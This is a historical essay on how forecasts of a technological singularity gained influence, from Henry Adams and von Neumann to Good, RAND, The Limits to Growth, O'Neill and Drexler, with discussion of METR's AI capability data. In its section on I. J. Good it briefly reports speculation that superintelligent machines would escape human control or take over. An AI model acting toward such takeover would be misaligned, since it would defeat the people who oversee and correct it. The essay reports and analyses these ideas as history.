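# How Forecasts of a Technological Singularity Gained Influence: Their Political, Cultural and Institutional History

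## What singularity forecasts claim and how a forecast gains influence

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, begins to change the world faster than people can follow or control. A singularity forecast predicts that this point is near, and usually gives a date. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such forecasts to 1904, before electronic computers existed, when the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its best-known statement at a NASA symposium in 1993. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed the work. The term roughly means AI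 so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it.

Whether a singularity forecast is true is a separate question from why people believe it. Their belief depends partly on who paid for the forecast, who published it, which communities passed it on and what kind of future people were ready to hear about at the time.

The predicted dates have varied considerably. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists 2000 from the statistician I. J. Good, 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2021 from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 2030 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These dates refer to different events, since Good meant a machine that far surpasses any human mind, while Kurzweil's 2030 was for human-level AI.

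### Three claims under one word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most of them into three groups. Yudkowsky had drawn the same three-way division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he founded. He stated each group's claim in a modest form and a strong one.

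Proponents of accelerating change claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In the strong form of the claim, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which a forecaster can predict when a given machine will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

In 1965, Good described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same in turn. In the strong form of this idea, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then reaches superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, before it meets any physical limit.

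Vinge's own claim was about foresight. Once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. Strongly put, it becomes wholly unpredictable, because anyone who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be as clever as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play at its level. (The illustration has a hole in it. A weak player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee who is going to win.)

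Although the modest forms of these claims support one another, the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This is a detailed prediction about a world that, under the strong claim about foresight, no one can predict. It also assumes today's pace of doubling, even though much faster designers would be at work if there were an intelligence explosion.

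So evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others, although writers on the subject often treat it as if it does. Faster chips, for example, are decent evidence that computing is accelerating, but they provide little evidence about whether a clever machine can build a cleverer one. Sandberg argues more generally that long historical series of inventions or economic output can probably neither support nor undermine claims about an intelligence explosion or a limit on foresight.

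Scholars disagree about which claims the word "singularity" implies. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning and growth to infinity as optional. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, requires acceleration, superintelligence and a sharp break in history. The definition affects who counts as a believer. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but Eden classes him as a critic because he sees no reason to think its arrival more momentous than earlier steps in cosmic evolution.

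### Why the shape of growth matters

Much of the argument about acceleration is about which curve growth follows. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year. If the rate stays at 1%, growth is exponential. If the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling of 10, growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If the rate rises in proportion to the quantity, reaching 2% when the quantity is 2 and 10% when it is 10, growth is hyperbolic.

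| Year | Exponential | S-curve (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 2.32 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 5.06 | none (infinite at year 100) |
| 300 | 20.09 | 7.57 | none |

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics of the exponential and hyperbolic cases in a single equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the speed of growth as

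$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the quantity and $k$ a constant. With $r = 1$ the solution is an exponential. With any $r$ above 1 the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. The hyperbola in the table has $r = 2$ and $k = 0.01$, which gives $A = 1/(1 - t/100)$, and at $t = 100$ the formula divides by zero. To get an S-curve, start from the exponential and subtract a term that is tiny at first and grows with the square of $A$.

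Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He suggests treating the infinite point as physicists often treat infinities in their own models, as a sign that the model must fail somewhere before it. He also shows that a small change in assumptions removes the infinity. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then, running twice as fast themselves, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each doubling takes at least some minimum time, say one month to build and test anything, the speed never becomes infinite. It would eventually double every month, which is still dramatic growth.

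A hyperbola has failed in this way before. Several researchers fitted one to the growth of world population, and Sandberg reports that they found a good fit. Population stopped following the curve around 1970.

Telling an exponential from an S-curve is harder. In the table, the two differ by less than 2% after 50 years and by about 6% after 90, and few measures of technology are precise enough to detect such small gaps. The S-curve doesn't reach its point of fastest growth until about year 198. Early figures don't reveal the height of the ceiling either, since raising it from 10 to 100 changes the value at year 90 only from 2.32 to 2.45. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the same problem with its own data on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warns that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data can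 yield wildly different ceilings.

METR's data have become a test case for whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same figures. Its fastest growth fell on 6 June 2025, so growth would already be slowing. The S-curve matched the raw figures more closely than METR's exponential did, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because METR had fitted its line to logarithms. Their second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for trained reasoning, stayed close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then flattened. They held that the data alone could not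 rule out either continued exponential growth or a slowdown.

By November 2026 the evidence favoured the exponential. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The dispute has partly moved from the shape of the curve to what the curve measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared one extrapolation of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated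 task lengths were 33 and 41 times those the companies reported for real work.

Longer and vaguer histories leave even more room to choose which curve to fit. The physicist Theodore Modis gathered turning points from the history of life and civilisation and found that one large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg, who recounts the episode, adds that recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic than remote ones, which alone would make history appear to speed up in any century. With data this ambiguous, a person's temperament and the mood of the time can easily determine which curve they draw.

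### How a forecast becomes influential

A forecast can change what people do long before anyone can check it. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how statements about future technology attract money and people and lead to rules in the present. In the basic sequence, a promise attracts resources, and both those who gave them and those who accepted them are then obliged to pursue what was promised.

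Hydrogen cars are an example of how a forecast gains influence. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research and said that the first car of a child born that day might run on hydrogen. Carmakers developed models, and in 2013 California's legislature reserved up to $20 million a year for filling stations until the state had at least a hundred. By then carmakers and station builders depended on each other, and officials had a programme to defend. Children born in 2003 reached driving age in 2019, when the United States had fewer than ten thousand hydrogen cars.

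Sometimes a forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and then its influence is harder to separate from its accuracy. Chip companies used Moore's law as a timetable, each expecting its rivals to keep to it, and their investment helped the doubling it predicted continue for decades. Fisher and Severini see a similar pressure in AI, where people who believe that a transformative technology is coming have a strong reason to try to build it first.

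Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is broader than a promise and changes more slowly. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) distinguishes it from expectations, which are the specific claims that build and sustain the shared vision. Jasanoff and Kim's own case was nuclear power, where much the same reactors served different public purposes in the United States and South Korea. American officials pictured the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible state would keep contained, while South Korean officials pictured it as a means of national development.

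The definition does not fully fit singularity forecasts, because an imaginary is a vision of a future that people want and many of these forecasts are warnings. But it does explain why institutions matter so much. As Barkett observes, a claim that carries no weight from an anonymous blogger becomes part of a shared vision when the head of a company building the technology makes it. A sponsor can have a similar effect with a much smaller commitment. A sponsor here is any organization that gives a forecast money, a platform or its good name, whether or not anyone there agrees with the content.

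### What origins can and cannot prove

A history of how a forecast gained influence does not establish whether the forecast is true. Treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, although the dream was not evidence for it.

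People arguing about AI often make this move or come close to it, and Fisher and Severini give several examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see the optimists' view as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a new eugenics. Even if each of them is right about the people they describe, that doesn't show whose view of AI is correct.

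However, a forecast's origins do affect how much to trust it. Most people cannot check a singularity forecast and have to rely on the forecaster's confidence. If funding, faith or fashion would have made the forecaster just as confident whatever the evidence, that confidence is no longer a reason to believe the forecast, though it may still be true. Fisher and Severini argue along these lines about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. They argue that whether someone expects AGI to transform society depends heavily on assumptions that technical skill does not settle, such as whether intelligence needs a biological body and how technology develops over the long run.

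### Emphasis, credibility and audience

The circumstances of a period can change which future forecasters emphasize. Eden points out that "the singularity" covers two different prospects: artificial minds that may endanger humanity, and human beings who merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Forecasters can use the same rising curve to illustrate either. Writers may turn from one to the other because of new evidence, or because of a war, an economic boom or a change of patron.

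Credibility is a separate matter and is harder to judge from texts. Barkett notes that a close reading of an essay shows how it is meant to persuade, but not whether it persuaded anyone. Finding that out requires surveys, budgets, reviews and the behaviour of people with something at stake. Credibility also differs between groups at the same time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies were seriously pursuing it.

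A forecast's influence also depends on who hears it. Although Good was an eminent academic, Chalmers found that Good's 1965 article had made little impression at the time, and that later discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. Reaching a larger audience does not necessarily make a forecast more widely believed. Films such as *The Terminator* brought the idea of dangerous machine intelligence to millions of people, but Eden complains that they made it easier to dismiss, because critics kept attacking the films' plots.

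## Ideas of accelerating progress from Henry Adams to the Cold War, 1904 to 1969

### Henry Adams and the coal supply

In 1906 the American historian Henry Adams privately printed a hundred copies of his memoir and sent them out for comment. In one chapter, *A Law of Acceleration*, dated 1904, he tried to measure how fast society was changing.

Adams chose coal because, he wrote, nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by it. He reckoned that the power people drew from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. But each ton yielded three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. On those figures, the tonnage grew only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Adams then applied the ten-year rule to steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower, and halving that seven times gives 234 horsepower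 for 1835. The arithmetic is right, but he did not compare the answer with any actual ship of 1835, so it isn't much of a test.

Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that the exact period hardly mattered once the reader accepted the acceleration. If the doubling time had shortened as he supposed, growth was faster than exponential.

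Adams also projected the rate into the future and thought every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would be "a sort of God" compared with earlier people. He thought another generation at the current pace would require "a new social mind", though he did not expect machines to supply it. He also allowed that thought might soon settle down, if it behaved like an explosive, or reach a limit, if it grew like a vegetable.

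Adams's idea of accelerating progress owed much to when and where he was writing. He was in his sixties and spent much of the year in Paris, where he half expected a bomb whenever he was near an official. He expected bombs, too, to double in force and number every ten years. Scientists had recently discovered radium, which convinced him that every atom held inexhaustible power. John Stuart Mill's generation had expected growth to level off into a stationary state, but Adams thought radium had discredited that belief.

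In an essay signed on 1 January 1909, Adams replaced the ten-year rule with a much steeper one. The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out a rule for the phases of matter, such as ice, water and steam. Adams proposed that human thought also changes phase abruptly, and that each phase moves at the square of the speed of the one before. He took this to mean that each phase lasts only the square root of the previous phase's duration. He started with a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, which began in 1600 and, he supposed, ended in 1900. He also tried an end date of 2000.

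| Phase | Mechanical Phase ends in 1900 | Mechanical Phase ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 160,000 years |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 400 years |
| Electric | 17.3 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | 4.2 years, to 1921 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams gives two dates, 1921 and 2025, for the end of the Ethereal Phase, when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. Both dates appear in the text that his brother Brooks later published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

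Adams's dates depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, because a square root gives a different length of time in years, months or centuries. If the Mechanical Phase is counted as 3 centuries, the Electric Phase lasts 1.73 centuries and the Ethereal Phase 1.32, so thought reaches its limit around 2205. If the phases are counted in months, thought reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The series can also continue past the point where he stopped it. Further square roots, in years, give phases of about 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2. The phases shrink towards one year each but never get shorter than that, so the series has no final date.

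It is hard to tell how seriously Adams meant any of this. He commented on the 1921 date, "It may well be!", and left it to physicists to find the right formula. He also thought the sequence might end in the long stationary period that Mill had foreseen. He died in 1918, the year his memoir went on public sale. In 1919 the memoir won a Pulitzer Prize and Brooks published the phase essay, two years before the first date it predicted.

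### Von Neumann's conversation with Ulam

Adams had pictured power leaping out of every atom. By 1945 physicists had built atomic weapons with help from John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who also shaped game theory and the modern computer. President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954, and he also chaired the committee on intercontinental missiles.

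John von Neumann is often said to have been the first to use "singularity" for a break in human history. The evidence is one sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked with him at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a posthumous tribute, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

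Ulam does not say when he and von Neumann had this conversation or which of them used the word. He told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of his account in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). The phrase may therefore be von Neumann's, Ulam's, or Ulam's summary of something neither man put quite that way.

In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. Near an ordinary infinite point, such as $x = 0$ in $1/x$, the size of a function grows without bound. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value, however close one looks, so it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The metaphor therefore fits a limit on foresight better than it fits infinite growth. Elsewhere in the tribute, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to analytic continuation, a method that extends a function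 beyond the region where it is known but cannot extend it to an essential singularity.

Von Neumann's published views help show what the two men may have had in mind. In 1955 *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980 for a series called "The Fabulous Future". The Free Press describes the series as optimistic except for one article, *Can We Survive Technology?* by von Neumann (1955), which he opened by announcing a crisis.

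He argued that the industrial revolution had brought cheaper energy, easier control of what people do and faster communication. Because human habits and reaction times hardly change, people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things over a wider area in the same time. For two centuries, expansion into new territory had absorbed the tensions that technology created, but technology now reached the whole earth and left no room to expand. He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. The crisis would probably grow far worse before 1980, he wrote, and nobody could say when or how it would end.

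In the second half of the essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints with comments, von Neumann rejected the idea of banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that only a world authority could enforce a ban. People able to create such an authority would already have solved the underlying problem. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote. The best he could offer was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He expected people to be deliberately changing the climate within a few decades, but the blog's editor observes that they still cannot even predict the effects in detail.

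Von Neumann's essay forecasts acceleration towards a point that nobody can see past, but it does not mention superhuman machines. It treats automation as a way to improve control in factories and planning offices, and it explains the vanishing safety margin in terms of geography and weapons. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman machines.

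Von Neumann also feared a war that did not come. According to his friend Ulam, he correctly foresaw much of the Second World War, but almost as soon as it ended he thought another calamity extremely likely. Ulam suspected that von Neumann expected history to be too rational, perhaps because of game theory.

### A population formula with a date

The first of these forecasts to contain a true mathematical singularity also used game theory. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a short paper on world population in *Science*, partly funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They proposed that human population growth per head should rise with numbers, whereas biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. They reasoned that people communicate and so can form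 coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and that a bigger coalition plays better.

They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, and population becomes infinite. In terms of the growth equation that Ord uses, this is hyperbolic growth with $r$ almost exactly 2.

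The formula differed from the 24 population estimates by only about 7% on average. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the population data available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. Their own margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day they announced, Friday 13 November 2026, was partly a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday. They were serious in arguing for birth control, and wrote that because technology had always managed to feed people, their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

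For 1975, the difference from 2026.87 is 51.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this becomes 49.86, and dividing 179 billion by 49.86 gives 3.59 billion. The table compares the values for this and other years with the United Nations' estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.66 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.15 |
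| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, made the same observation about 1994. By then, growth had already stopped following the formula, which requires the growth rate to keep rising, to 1.9% a year in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and fell to about 1.3% by 2000. Because the population was already ahead of the forecast when growth slowed, anyone checking only the totals would have considered the forecast successful for about twenty years after it had failed.

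The paper reached a wide public quickly. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly used it as material three times. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as the latest man "to cry extinction of the human race", but one who did it with scholarly equations. News sites returned to the story in 2026, for example in Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The predicted date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Later forecasters of a technological singularity fitted the same curve, a hyperbola, to other data series.

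### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Von Foerster attributed growth to more minds working together, but the British statistician Irving John Good thought it would come from better minds. During the Second World War, the chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited Good to Bletchley Park, where he broke German codes alongside Alan Turing and worked on the theory behind Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. He and Turing talked there about intelligent machines, and by 1951 Turing was saying in public that such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and probably take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's own version of the idea to 1959, six years before the paper that people now quote.

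That paper is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes only a few sentences:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
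5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow largely from the definition. But Good claims too much with the word "unquestionably." He does not rule out the possibility that each improvement a machine makes to its own design will be harder than the last, in which case progress would slow down instead of exploding.

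The argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine has already been built. Good's reasons for expecting one were separate and more speculative. He had studied the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how brain cells learn, and in 1960 IBM had asked him to assess the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He came to believe that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that fits today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the budget might well make it ultraintelligent. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would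 build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good began the paper with the claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this with the arms race and with Good's wartime experience. Barrat infers that, because a computing machine had helped to save Britain in the 1940s, Good thought a more intelligent one might save everyone in the 1960s. This fits what Good had written a few years earlier. Good (1962) imagined machines giving sensible political and economic advice as "an effective deus ex machina". He thought this advice would be needed because the machines would also cause problems, including unemployment.

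Good's paper also has a faint link to a Cold War sponsor. In his 1964 draft, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, he thanks a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), where he had been working and which did research for the Pentagon. This shows that a defence contractor supported him while he wrote, but not that anyone there wanted the paper. His academic colleagues took little notice of it, but Stanley Kubrick hired him as an adviser on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film with a murderous computer.

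Good later changed his mind about what such machines would do for people. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person autobiography for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy years later from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good recalled his opening sentence about survival, written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that the right word was "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he added. Good still expected an intelligence explosion, and he changed his view of its outcome because of how nations behave rather than anything new in computing.

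### RAND, Delphi and Herman Kahn

None of these men forecast for a living, but by the 1960s other people did, largely because of the US Air Force. A bomber or missile took years to develop, so officers had to decide what to build for a war a decade away. In 1946 the Army Air Forces paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to set up a research group called Project RAND, which became an independent nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, in 1948. Von Neumann was one of its consultants.

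RAND's best-known forecasting tool was the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed there. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, then revise their estimates over several rounds after reading a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Anonymity is meant to keep the most senior or most talkative person from swaying the group. In the first experiment, in the early 1950s, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. Nobody was able to check whether the final estimates were right. The method reliably brings experts closer together, but they may converge on a wrong answer.

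In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* applied Delphi to the future in general. The panel's median forecast was 1990 for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and 2010 for a direct link between a brain and a computer that would extend human intelligence. So a panel convened by a respected institution expected very clever machines even sooner than Good did. But the report listed them beside automatic translation and weather control, and did not treat any item as one that would overturn the other forecasts.

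Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, turned this kind of work into a public career. He became famous in 1960 with *On Thermonuclear War*, in which he calmly compared possible nuclear wars by how many millions of people each would kill. He preferred to work with scenarios, detailed stories of how events might unfold, which planners could use without believing they would come true. In 1961 he left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, which sold studies of the future to government departments and later to corporations.

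In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the century ended, including home computers, pocket telephones, artificial moons to light the night and long human hibernation. They also expected that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of the mental abilities that seem most human. Even so, their standard forecast was "surprise-free", meaning that it mostly continued existing trends. This suited customers such as ministries and oil companies, which could plan around rising incomes and cheaper computers but could do very little with advice that nobody can foresee anything after a certain date. This may help to explain why the new profession brought long-range forecasts money and respectability but did little for Good's idea.

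### Gunther Stent and the end of progress

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress was about to end, and he took its great speed as evidence. He reasoned that if there is any limit to what people can discover or want, faster progress will reach it sooner.

Stent's own field seemed to support his view. Biologists had found the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked out the genetic code by 1966, and he thought only details remained. He expected other sciences either to run out of important questions or to keep producing answers too costly and obscure for the public to care about. He thought the arts were nearing a similar end, because composers and painters had thrown off one rule after another until, with music written by chance, there were hardly any left to break.

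Stent also thought that people would stop wanting progress. He believed that ambition came from insecurity, which prosperity was removing. He taught at Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco's hippies, and saw them as early members of the coming society because they had grown up in comfort and saw no reason to strive. He expected most people eventually to live the same way, much as he believed the settlers of Polynesia had done once they found islands where life was easy.

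Like Good, Stent was an accomplished scientist who had watched his field advance very quickly. Good thought the acceleration of the time was only beginning, while Stent thought it was nearing its limit, and nobody in the 1960s had measurements that could settle the question. Stent soon seemed mistaken about biology, because researchers learned to cut and splice genes in the early 1970s, and the twentieth century ended without the machine Good had predicted. Vinge later cited Good on superhuman minds, and Stent on the glut of unabsorbed riches that Vinge expected if such minds never came.

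## Space settlement, nanotechnology and science fiction, 1970 to 1989

### The Limits to Growth

Stent had expected progress to end because people would lose interest in it. Three years later, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that growth would end because the earth would run short of resources. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of industrialists, officials and scientists. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research.

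Their computer model, World3, tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and remaining non-renewable resources. If nobody changed course, the model produced a collapse before 2100. As the best ores ran out, mining took more of the capital that would otherwise have replaced worn-out factories, so industry shrank. Farming needed industry's fertilizer and machines, so it shrank too, and the death rate rose. When the researchers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They then added ample nuclear energy, recycling, cleaner factories, doubled harvests and perfect birth control, and growth still ended before 2100.

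The book drew much of its force from the arithmetic of exponential growth. Suppose a mineral would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate $r$. It will actually last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

years. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last only 154.

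In World3, better technology was a one-off improvement, while demand grew exponentially. In 1973 critics at the University of Sussex changed the model so that technology also improved exponentially, by one or two per cent a year, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. The dispute was therefore largely about whether technological progress compounds, as singularity forecasters assume.

In the comments below Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?*, the physicist Richard Jones also objects that population growth had already begun to slow and that high prices usually lead people to find substitutes for scarce materials, though he notes that prices have not done this for greenhouse gases. A reader who had studied with the Meadowses replied that the model had tracked population fairly well and that extra resources only postpone the collapse.

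The book sold millions of copies, and to many readers the oil embargo of October 1973 seemed to confirm it. Technological optimists had to answer it because it had already allowed for a good deal of new technology and concluded that this would not be enough. According to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, the remaining options were to leave the planet or to deploy radically new technology on it.

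### Gerard O'Neill and the L5 Society

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed settling in space. In 1969 he asked a class of first-year students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding industrial civilisation, and they concluded that it was not. After several rejections, he published the case for space settlement in *Physics Today* in September 1974. He proposed rotating cylinders built from lunar material, with farms and towns on their inner walls. The smallest would hold 10,000 people and could be ready by 1988. The largest, 32 kilometres long, might hold 20 million by 2008.

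In a paper quoted by Leachman, O'Neill presented his colonies partly as a way to protect the biosphere from industry and transport and to keep the earth from overheating. This environmental argument helped him find supporters outside physics. Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the counterculture, ran a foundation that gave $600 towards O'Neill's first small conference in 1974.

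In the summer of 1975, NASA brought about thirty engineers, scientists and students to its Ames Research Center in California for ten weeks to design a settlement. They chose a wheel 1.8 kilometres across for 10,000 people, turning once a minute. For someone standing inside the rim, 895 metres from the centre, the acceleration is

$$\omega^2 r = 0.105^2 \times 895 \approx 9.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which matches gravity on Earth. They put the cost at about $190 billion, several times that of the Apollo programme. The settlers would earn it back by building satellites to beam solar power to Earth. The physics was sound, but the budget depended on cheap shuttle flights and on customers for the power, and the shuttle turned out to be far more expensive than its designers had promised.

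That year two enthusiasts in Arizona, Carolyn and Keith Henson, founded the L5 Society, named after a point on the Moon's orbit where a settlement could keep a steady position relative to the Earth and Moon. Members had the slogan "L5 in '95" and planned to dissolve the society at a mass meeting at L5. Only about 10,000 people ever belonged, but in 1980 the society's lobbying helped keep the United States out of a treaty that might have restricted private mining on the Moon.

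O'Neill became famous, appearing on celebrity talk shows and magazine covers, according to Centauri Dreams, but he did not get the money to build a settlement. In 1977 Senator William Proxmire, who had a large say in NASA's spending, promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy". By 1988 nobody was building a space settlement of any size.

### Eric Drexler and molecular machines

Eric Drexler met O'Neill's circle as an MIT student. He worked on the 1975 study and helped build a prototype of the electromagnetic launcher that O'Neill hoped would throw lunar soil into space. He then turned to molecular engineering, arguing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981 that engineers could learn to design molecular machines, since living cells already use proteins as machinery.

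Drexler's popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), centred on the "assembler", a device that would put molecules together piece by piece and so build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. He imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, assemblers. Given enough raw material, they would outweigh the earth in less than two days, though the supply would run out long before then. Drexler promised that self-copying would bring extraordinary abundance, and warned that runaway copies might destroy life.

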